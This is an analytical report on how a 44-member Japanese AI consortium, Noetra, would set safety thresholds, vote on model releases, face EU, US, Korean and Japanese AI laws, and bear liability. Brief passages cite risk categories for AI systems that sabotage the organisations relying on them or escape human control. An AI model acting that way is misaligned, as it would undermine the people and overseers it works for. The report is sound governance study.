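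The power to cut off access is most dangerous to a member that has already spent money adapting to the model. Suppose a toolmaker with 1 percent of the shares spends 1 billion yen redesigning its machines around the consortium's model. The new designs are worth 1.6 billion yen with the model and nothing without it. Whoever controls access can threaten to cut the toolmaker off unless it pays more. If the two split the 1.6 billion yen evenly, the toolmaker gets 800 million and loses 200 million on the redesign. Economists call this hold-up, and a toolmaker that expects it will not redesign its machines, even though the redesign would create 600 million yen of value. A long licence at a fixed price would protect the toolmaker better than a few more shares.

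Hart and Moore also concluded that, in their model, two parties should never both have a veto over the same asset, because each could hold up the other. This counts against giving every member a veto over the weights. But their model covers only how ownership affects willingness to invest. A consortium might reasonably accept some lost investment in exchange for a better chance of stopping a dangerous release.

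**Engineers.** Noetra relies on seconded engineers. Under an ordinary secondment, their home company remains their employer and usually decides their next job and promotion. It may also be able to recall them, depending on the secondment agreement, but Noetra has not published any of these agreements. The engineers themselves also have influence because they see test results first, and a board of outsiders may learn of a dangerous capability only if the engineers report it.

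Preferred Networks is the best evidence that a company can have more influence than its stake suggests. It is not a core member, but its chief executive leads Noetra's model development and it has lent Noetra some of its language-model engineers. Noetra would struggle to replace those engineers if they were withdrawn during a training run. But withdrawing them would put a lot at risk for Preferred Networks, because NEDO also funds one of Preferred Networks' own models. The company probably has more influence through everyday technical choices than through any threat to withdraw its engineers.

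Software that a member licenses to a consortium creates a similar dependence. According to Chambers, a joint venture usually must stop using licensed intellectual property when the venture agreement ends, but keeps anything a member transferred outright. Members generally prefer to license what they also use in their own business, which is likely to include their best AI tools.

The company that runs the computers can raise its price when a contract comes up for renewal, or put another customer first when chips are scarce. It may also be able to copy the model weights stored there, unless the contract and the security system prevent it. It doesn't need a vote to do any of these things. SoftBank has promised to supply AI infrastructure to Noetra, but Honda's text of the July announcement gives no prices or terms.

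How much power this gives SoftBank depends on whether Noetra could use another provider. The announcement refers to "providers", so SoftBank is probably not the only one. Moving a large training run is still slow and expensive, so a threat made during a run is more serious than one made beforehand. SoftBank's power should shrink from June 2028, when Noetra expects to open its own centre. MPost's *SoftBank Group, NEC Corporation, Honda Motor And Sony Group Form Joint Venture* reports that SoftBank's parent group borrowed $40 billion, partly to invest in OpenAI. With these other interests in AI, SoftBank could survive a failure at Noetra more easily than a startup that had built its products on the model.

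Supplying data gives a company power only if withholding that data would change the result. Noetra's investors include three makers of machine tools. If records from any one of them were enough to train the model, none could demand much in return, but if the model needed records from all three, each would have a veto, even with 1 percent of the shares.

A manufacturer can bargain hard before it hands over its records, but it has little left to withhold once the model has trained on them. Noetra's plan to collect new data every year would help suppliers by giving them another chance to refuse with each annual version. A manufacturer that wants a say over access to the model would therefore do better to supply its data in yearly batches than all at once.

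**Customers.** A customer that provides most of a company's income can demand changes by threatening to leave. Under the April plan, Honda was to be the first company to use Noetra's model, and an early customer can shape a product before others see it. But for some years, Honda's orders are unlikely to matter as much as NEDO's contract. NEDO pays for the research, owns the resulting intellectual property and can end the project at a stage gate. Although it does not appear to own any shares, it holds many of what Grossman and Hart call residual control rights.

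## How a consortium sets a safety threshold

To set and apply a safety threshold, developers name a danger, choose a test for it, fix the level that triggers action, run the test, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and decide whether to release the model. In a single company, everyone responsible for these steps answers to the same management. In a consortium, rival companies may be responsible for different steps, and a strict level gives little protection if the member that runs the test needs the model to pass.

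OpenAI made all six decisions in 2026 for its model Astra. The danger was hacking, and the threshold was the level OpenAI calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human help. After early tests in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, so it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

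Reaching the Critical level did not stop the release, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at that level but does not ban release. A model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

A consortium would have to divide the burden of those safeguards among its members. Monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also admitted that limiting Astra's hacking skills would block some legitimate security work, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026). A member that sells security software would lose more from such limits than a steelmaker would.

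The table compares who makes each decision. The right-hand column assumes a jointly owned company whose founders have agreed nothing special about safety.

| Decision | Single company | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Name the danger | Safety staff propose it, executives adopt it | The board, if anyone raises it |
| Choose the test | Safety staff | Engineers on loan from members |
| Fix the level | Executives; at Anthropic, the board approves changes | The board, by majority |
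| Run the test | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | Whoever has the weights and the computers |
| Judge the safeguards | An advisory group at OpenAI; the chief executive and a safety officer at Anthropic | Nobody in particular until the members appoint someone |
| Decide on release | Usually executives | The board, by majority |

### Dangers and tests

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria a danger must meet for the company to track it. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo.

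Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. One covers AI systems that help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers systems that replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The other two cover systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them and systems that automate research in sensitive fields. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and large-scale manipulation.

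A consortium could easily copy such a list. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023 and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. Nvidia, which founded the Nemotron Coalition, is one of the 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which tests AI models, so it already has a policy to offer its partners. METR counts Nvidia among the eight companies that set conditions for halting development, but not among the nine that cover how often they test.

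Left to themselves, consortium members would probably name the dangers for which their own customers could sue them. A bank would name fraud, and a toolmaker would name a robot arm hitting a worker. Neither has much commercial reason to pay for testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, even though the model might need that test.

The choice of test can matter as much as the level of the threshold. Google tries to give a model the extra tools and computing power that a real attacker would use, because a model tested without them looks safer than it is. METR found that only seven of the 12 companies address this problem in their policies, and Nvidia is not one of the seven. Consortium members that want a quick release could therefore get one by choosing an easy test, without changing the threshold.

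Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests mainly on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Competitors who jointly own a company have less trust to rely on, so they have reason to put the test for crossing a threshold in writing before training starts. Written tests go out of date quickly, so the members also need to agree on who may replace them.

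### The level that triggers action

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level so that it can prepare before a model reaches it. A consortium probably needs a wider gap because its members may first argue about who pays for new safeguards, which Google can approve internally.

Some published thresholds make little sense in another organisation because they refer to the developer's own staff. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Google's equivalent is a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI. Noetra planned to start with only about 100 engineers and researchers, so a model that could replace all of them might be far less capable than one that could replace Anthropic's.

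Google and Anthropic also consider what other developers have released. Google considers the added risk of a release low if equally capable public models have few safeguards. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will determine the pace of development. When a comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's executives also need approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

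A consortium well behind the frontier could use the same reasoning to justify almost any release. Noetra's first model only has to match existing open models, so its language abilities would add little risk. The reasoning is weaker for abilities that no public model has. Noetra may develop some of these, because it plans a later model that understands physical space and materials.

### Who runs the test and who accepts the result

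At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's experts write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can continue. Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify, must accept the safety case.

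OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that a company can delay a product for safety, but OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. A consortium with one model and a yearly release target would find it harder to wait.

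Engineers seconded to Noetra might test whether a model is dangerous and later return to a shareholder that wanted it released. Outside testers would reduce this conflict of interest. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities before release. Anthropic has a process for outside review of its risk reports, but it guarantees a review only in limited cases, such as when its trustees ask for one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, a rule that would exclude all 44 shareholders if Noetra adopted it.

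Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. Noetra could do the same, but many of the readers would come from competing companies and might learn trade secrets. An engineer who reported a breach would need protection from both Noetra and the company that lent the engineer.

### When four members get most of the gains

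After the test, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and members gain very different amounts from a release. In the invented consortium described earlier, four core members hold 15 percent each and forty minority members hold 1 percent each. Release would earn each core member 20 billion yen, because it has products ready to use the model, and each minority member 100 million yen. The expected harm is 100 billion yen, which could mean a 1 percent chance of an accident costing 10 trillion yen. The consortium's company would pay for 20 billion yen of this harm, with members sharing the loss in proportion to their stakes, and outsiders would bear the other 80 billion yen.

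| | Each core member | Each minority member | All 44 members | Outsiders | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 20 | 0.1 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Expected loss | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Result | +17 | −0.1 | +64 | −80 | −16 |

If the shareholders vote on release, it passes by 60 votes to 40 and society loses 16. The minority members vote against release to avoid losing 0.1 each, not to protect outsiders. If they each stood to gain 0.3 instead, they would vote for release too.

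Any company might release a model when outsiders bear most of the harm. Shared ownership adds another problem, because the core members get 95 percent of the gains but pay only 60 percent of the company's costs. The next table shows how much difference this makes by comparing the consortium with a single owner that receives the whole gain of 84 and bears the company's entire share of the harm. It gives the expected harm above which each would stop a release. For society, that limit should be 84.

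| Share of harm the company pays | Majority vote | Single owner | Every member has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 667 | 420 | 50 |
| 50% | 267 | 168 | 20 |
| 100% | 133 | 84 | 10 |

In the top row, for instance, a core member pays 15 percent of the company's 20 percent share of the harm, or 3 percent of the total. Its gain of 20 covers this payment until the harm reaches 667.

Under a majority vote, the consortium's limit is always about 59 percent higher than a single owner's, so pooling loosens the threshold. Even full liability would not fix this. A single owner that had to pay for all the harm would not release the model, because the harm of 100 exceeds the benefit of 84. In the consortium, each core member would pay 15 and still come out 5 ahead, while each minority member would lose 0.9.

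The threshold becomes stricter if every member can veto a release, which has the same effect as requiring unanimity. A veto would block the harmful release in the example. But at 20 percent liability it would also block a release with an expected harm of 60, even though that release would leave society 24 better off.

The core members could also pay the minority members to consent. Each of the forty would need slightly more than 0.1, or just over 4 in total, while the core members would gain 68 between them. Society would still lose 16, because these payments only move money between members. With such deals, the limit under unanimity would rise from 50 to 420, the same as a single owner's. A veto therefore protects the member that holds it, but it protects outsiders only if that member refuses to sell.

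Dividing the company's losses according to what each member gains from the model would work better. Each core member would then cover almost 24 percent of them. If the company were fully liable, a core member would pay 23.8 to gain 20, and all 44 members would vote against release. This would require rivals to tell each other how much they earn from the model. The company would also need insurance or guarantees from its members, since shareholders normally lose no more than they invested.

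### A core member with a reputation to lose

Pooling can also make a threshold stricter even when no member has a veto. Suppose one core member is a carmaker, and drivers would blame it for an accident. It expects to lose another 18 from damage to its brand, which turns its gain of 17 into a loss of 1. It joins the minority members in voting against release, and the release fails by 55 votes to 45. A single owner with the same brand would still gain 46, so it would release the model.

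This result depends on whether the board or the shareholders vote. If the board decides and the four core members have split its seats equally, the carmaker's nominees lose three to one and the minority members have no vote. Even at a shareholders' meeting, the other three core members need only six more votes, which they could buy for just over 0.6.

The carmaker could still refuse to put the model in its cars. Honda, the planned first user of Noetra's model, might end up in this position. But a shared company can shield its owners' reputations. If the public blames Noetra for an accident rather than its owners, each owner has less reputation at stake than if it had released the model alone.

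Members may also disagree about how dangerous a model is. Suppose a model is safe, but each of 44 members has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. If their errors are independent and each member has a veto, the chance that at least one blocks the release is 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90 percent.

A consortium that wants a cautious safety threshold has to control copies of the model's weights as well as the vote on release. If 45 members each hold a copy they can publish alone, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one will publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. The real figure would be lower, because members who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes.

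### NEDO's criteria for Noetra

NEDO asked applicants to set numerical targets, such as benchmark scores, justify them, and explain how they would reach them. Applicants also had to avoid infringing intellectual property in data or existing models, and to prevent technology leaks, including through research partners. NEDO said it would keep checking the precautions against leaks after choosing a winner.

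Applicants also had to identify the main risks, but NEDO's examples (technology, data and computing resources) were mostly risks to the project's success, not dangers the finished model could pose to others. NEDO wanted a clear strategy for what to publish and what to protect, and a way to publish results quickly.

Neither the call for proposals nor NEDO's basic plan contains a danger threshold. Noetra may still have proposed one in its unpublished application or adopted one since, or NEDO may have made one a condition of the award. NEDO could also add one later, when METI's governing board reviews the project's targets.

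The call's closest thing to a danger test is a reminder about export controls. Companies need METI's permission to give foreigners certain listed technologies, and sometimes unlisted technology that the recipient might put to military use. NEDO can cancel the contract if a company breaches these controls. But the controls depend largely on who receives the technology, so they would not normally stop Noetra from giving a dangerous model to a company in Japan.

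NEDO used similar criteria when it invited bids for the narrower robot models that companies such as SB Intuitions are now developing. In NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）（補助）【GX】」の公募要領* (2026), the mandatory "governance and security" criteria cover intellectual property and the security of robots bought abroad. To prevent leaks, companies must limit access to core technology, and should give staff who have access pay or positions good enough to keep them from leaving.

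That programme could still produce safety evidence for Noetra. Each developer has to test its model on a real machine, in the place where a customer would use it, and pass results to Noetra's project. NEDO wants these trials to show how well a model performs and where it can be used. A developer might well find situations where its robot is unsafe, but NEDO and METI had not yet decided what developers must share.

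### Safety tests for robots

Robot makers already work with safety standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that help people move around. Manufacturers have to identify hazards and reduce them, for instance by limiting a robot's speed and force or making it stop when somebody comes too close. If these protections run separately from the AI, they work whichever model controls the robot. But the standards apply to machines, not foundation models, so Noetra can't certify its weights under them. The robot's maker and the company that installs it have to do most of the work of identifying and reducing hazards.

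Japan's AI Safety Institute has a robotics group that studies how robots that talk to people can cause harm. AIST leads the group, which includes Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Panasonic. Its work covers physical risks such as collisions, psychological risks such as offensive remarks, and social risks such as a robot that leads people into danger, according to 中坊 (2026), in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*.

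The group tested its ideas on real machines. In one trial, a robot took a drink order, collected the drink from a café and carried it to a meeting room. Assessors watched the whole system, including its sensors and controls, and looked for risks that their checklist had missed. They found the checklist weak in three areas:

- unusual events, such as a delivery that interrupts the wrong meeting
- changes in the surroundings, such as a mismatch with the robot's map that leads to a collision
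- people's reactions, such as falling over in surprise or losing trust in the robot

In the other trial, two small delivery robots met traffic cones and pedestrians. AIST's robot steered around the cones by itself, while Panasonic's stopped and alerted a remote operator, who drove it past them. The group saw no particular difference between the two. It assessed whether bystanders could predict each robot's movements, whether the robot kept a safe margin when it was unsure, and whether the operator had enough information to know when to step in. The trial used only a few staged obstacles, so it can't show how often either method would fail on a busy pavement.

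These criteria are a good start on choosing a test, but the group has not yet set a level for them that would keep a robot out of use. METI acknowledged a wider gap in January. Its *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026) says that researchers can assess how a model handles text or images separately but have no systematic way to assess the risks when a model combines them and acts on the physical world.

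METI wants AIST to develop such methods and try them on four products or services by March 2027, two of them involving robots that work alongside people. It also wants the results to contribute to international standards. Noetra plans to finish its first model by the same month, so the tests may come too late for that release. That would matter less for the first model, which mainly reasons in Japanese, than for later models that will control machines.

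The robotics group plans to turn to industrial robots that move around and work beside people, which are closer to what many of Noetra's shareholders make. It also wants companies to state in their contracts who is responsible for what, and to keep logs that others can check. Noetra will supply the weights, a robot maker will adapt them, and a factory will run the machine. Without such a contract, Noetra could leave the danger tests to the robot maker while the robot maker assumes Noetra has already done them.

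## Which company safety laws hold responsible

Noetra and a robot maker can agree by contract which of them tests a model for danger, but a regulator doesn't have to accept their choice. Each safety law defines the responsible company differently, and most definitions fit a single developer better than a group of 44.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who is responsible for the model | Test for the strictest duties |
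|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | The "provider" that markets it under its own name | More than 10²⁵ operations in training |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The "frontier developer" that trained it | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | The developer that trained it | At least 10²⁶ operations, and two other conditions |
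| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force | No single company | None |

An operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication.

### The European Union: the name on the model

Under the AI Act, a provider is a body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only controlled a robot's arms would probably fall outside the definition, but Noetra's planned models also produce text.

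The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat the coordinator as the provider when many organisations build a model for a consortium, though the provider may be the consortium itself. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Noetra is a company with its own name, so it would probably be the provider, not its shareholders. Nvidia would probably be the provider of Nemotron 4 Super, even though Mistral is helping to develop it. Responsibility is less clear for OpenEuroLLM, whose coordinator works at Charles University. The university could be answerable for a model that 20 organisations built, but it might argue that the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

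Every provider needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation, unless it releases the model under a genuinely open licence. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers, even if the licence is open.

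The Commission can order a recall or impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is higher only when turnover exceeds €500 million. A new consortium's turnover may be well below that, in which case its maximum fine would be €15 million unless the Commission also counted its members' turnover.

A provider can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it complies. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that don't sign have to explain their compliance in other ways and should expect more scrutiny, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Signatories send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model covered by the safety chapter. A coordinator's signature does not bind its partners, so the coordinator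 would need contracts requiring them to supply test results.

A consortium's supply terms can also make a member the provider. Suppose Noetra gives its model to a robot maker in Japan, which sells robots containing it in Europe. Noetra would normally be the provider, but if its terms clearly exclude the EU, the robot maker becomes the provider of a model it didn't train and is probably also breaking its licence. A minority member that exports to Europe should check those terms before it redesigns its products.

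In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to give the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose maker also provides the underlying model or belongs to the "same undertaking" as the model's provider. EU competition law generally uses that term for companies under common control. The AI Office would probably supervise a chatbot that Nvidia built on its Nemotron models. If a company that owned 1 percent of Noetra built a chatbot on Noetra's model, national regulators would probably supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office supervised the model.

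The amended Act also covers members that build high-risk systems, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with the shared model. The bank and the model's supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the bank needs, even if the weights are open. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

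### Noetra's planned computers and the legal thresholds

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (utilisation), and the training time in seconds. Noetra plans to have about 27,500 chips. Assume that each can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, that utilisation is 35 percent and that training lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

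27,500 × 10¹⁶ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The real speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. NVIDIA publishes training speeds for three sizes:

| Number format | Operations per second per chip | Total in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed speed | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 30 days |
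| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 4-bit | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 8 hours | 3.4 days |

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Noetra could therefore increase its legally counted operations almost ninefold by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, with the same chips and training time. In practice the increase would probably be smaller, because utilisation tends to fall at higher speeds.

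All these totals are above every threshold, but they assume the whole centre is used for one model for three months. With a tenth of the chips and 16-bit numbers, the total would be 3.0 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American and Korean ones.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's design. For many large language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so training them takes fewer operations. If Noetra's model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. OpenEuroLLM's planned 8-billion-parameter model would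 need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

A consortium may need its members' records to calculate the total computation used to train a model. The Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data, even data that the developer discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a member simulates factory scenes on its own computers and gives them to the consortium, those operations count. The provider must estimate the total before the main training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed 10²⁵ operations.

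A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. A consortium as far behind the leaders as the Korean teams would have a good case, but it would have to meet the stricter duties until the Commission agreed. Its safeguards would not help its case, because the Commission considers only whether the model needs them.

### California and New York: who controls the developer

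*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner.

Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A robot arm that injures one worker would not qualify. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

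Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

Suppose the invented consortium's company earns $50 million a year and each of its four core members earns $20 billion. The result depends on who controls the company:

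- If one core member holds 51 percent, its revenue counts and the company is a large frontier developer.
- If the four hold 15 percent each and vote independently, none of them controls the company. Only the $50 million counts, so it is not a large frontier developer.
- If the four have agreed to vote together, a court might find that they control it jointly and count all $80 billion of their revenue.

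SB 53 does not define control. American securities rules, which define affiliates in almost the same words as SB 53, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. If a court used that definition, a consortium member that supplied the chief executive and the computers might count as controlling the company even if it held far less than half the shares.

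Under the affiliate test, a venture without a controlling shareholder probably doesn't have to count its members' revenue, however large they are, but it still has to count its own. If most of NEDO's first-year funding, which may be as much as $2.4 billion, counts as revenue, Noetra is well over the $500 million threshold. Noetra might record less revenue, because part of the money may buy equipment that NEDO owns. California would also need a basis for applying its law to a Japanese company, such as Noetra offering its model in the state.

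The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million (about 160 million yen) per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. In the earlier example, each core member gained 20 billion yen from a release, more than a hundred times the maximum penalty.

Secondment creates another gap. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but a seconded engineer's employer may not be a frontier developer. That employer could punish the engineer later without breaking this rule, though California's general whistleblower law might still apply.

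New York will soon have nearly the same test. In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act that adopted California's revenue threshold and capped penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IRMI reports that the Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might cover a foreign consortium once someone in New York runs its model.

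Officials in both states could close the affiliate gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether lawmakers should update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use that power to define control in a joint venture.

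### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the duties for "high-performance" AI fall on the developer that trained the model. That developer may have to set up a risk management plan and measures to protect users, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A model counts as high-performance only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, is state of the art and could have widespread effects on life, safety or basic rights.

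In LG's team, the responsible company would probably be LG's research arm, not the partners that supply computers or data. If the government creates a special purpose company to train the national model, that company would probably become responsible instead. The 10,000 Rubin GPUs that the government plans to buy could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation, just over the threshold. But the duties might not apply to a Korean model as far behind the leaders as today's, because it would not be state of the art.

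The ministry's guidelines on who owes which duty are not legally binding and will probably change, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A Korean consortium would therefore be safer if its own agreement named the responsible company.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, has no compute threshold or fines. Companies that develop, supply or use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's AI policies, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The Act can apply to Noetra, to the robot maker that adapts its model and to the factory that uses the robot, but it makes none of them responsible for the model as a whole. The state has far more power over Noetra through NEDO's contract than through the Act.

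### When a member changes the shared model

Many members will fine-tune the shared model, or train it further on their own data. In the EU, a member that does this for itself normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training. If the consortium used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and told its members so, a member would have to use more than 10²⁶ to become a provider. Reaching that amount would take about four and a half years on 500 Rubin GPUs, using 16-bit numbers at 35 percent utilisation.

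If the consortium keeps its training compute secret and the member cannot estimate it, the member's threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 30 times lower than it would be if the consortium disclosed the figure, and the same 500 GPUs would pass it in 55 days.

A member that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, the member must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of its new version. These duties don't apply to a member that fine-tunes the model on the consortium's behalf, because the consortium remains the provider. When a member fine-tunes through an API, the Commission considers who controls the weights.

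SB 53's wording is harder to apply. A model's compute total includes the original training and any later changes by the developer, but the law defines a frontier developer as one who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning will not make a consortium member a frontier developer if the member counts only its own operations. But if it must also count the original training, even slight fine-tuning of a frontier model will make it one.

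The first reading fits the wording better. Under the second, a carmaker with billions in revenue could have to publish a safety framework for a model it had only adapted, while the consortium that trained the model would be exempt because it has no controlling shareholder. In South Korea, too, a company can become responsible by substantially modifying a model.

### Who pays for harm

These laws give little direct help to someone injured by a model. SB 53 requires planning and reporting but does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Victims have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

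A jointly owned company limits what its members can lose. Suppose the invented consortium's company has 150 billion yen in assets and no insurance, and its model causes an accident costing 10 trillion yen. The company can pay only 1.5 percent of the damage. A core member with 15 percent of the shares loses at most 22.5 billion yen, its share of the assets. If releasing the model earns that member 20 billion yen whether or not the accident happens, the member can expect to profit unless the chance of an accident is above 89 percent.

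Limited liability does not protect consortium members from claims over their own actions. In Japan, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of negligence. That law covers only physical goods, so it applies to a robot but not to a model's weights alone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also covers software, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a victim could claim against both the robot maker and a consortium that had supplied a defective model commercially.

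When several companies are liable for the same harm, a victim can often claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards 10 billion yen and finds the consortium's company 70 percent at fault and a toolmaker 30 percent. The toolmaker may have to pay everything and then try to recover 7 billion from the company. If the company has only 2 billion, the toolmaker bears 8 billion, even if it owns just 1 percent of the company's shares. The members could agree in advance to cover each other's losses, but this would not reduce what the victim could claim.

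Under Japan's Companies Act, a director who neglects their duties knowingly or through gross negligence is also personally liable to outsiders for the resulting harm. A director nominated by a core member would risk this liability by voting to release a model after seeing alarming test results.

Firms that cooperate only by contract have no joint company to absorb claims. Each is liable for its own mistakes, and a court may treat firms that share profits as partners, who usually have unlimited liability.

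Owning the intellectual property in Noetra's model would not normally make NEDO liable for an accident. A victim would have to show that NEDO was at fault, for instance because it pressed for a release despite a known danger. NEDO is not the model's provider under EU law while Noetra releases the model under its own name. It could become one by releasing the model itself, since the definition includes public agencies.

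NEDO's ownership may also leave less for victims to claim. If Noetra went bankrupt after an accident, its creditors generally could not seize the intellectual property or equipment that belongs to NEDO, and those are probably the project's most valuable assets.

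## Who owns the weights and who may use the model

Under Japan's usual rule for research that the state commissions, Noetra would own whatever it created. NEDO's standard contract lets a contractor keep any intellectual property it reports. If the government asks, NEDO can demand a free licence in the public interest. It can also make the contractor license a right to another company if that right has gone unused for a long time without good reason.

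NEDO rejected this rule for the half of the project that builds the model. It argued in its call for proposals that the model would be most useful as infrastructure for a wide range of Japanese companies, and that no single business should monopolise its commercial use. It therefore issued special terms on 15 May 2026 that give NEDO the intellectual property. Applications had closed three weeks earlier, but applicants already knew the main idea from the call.

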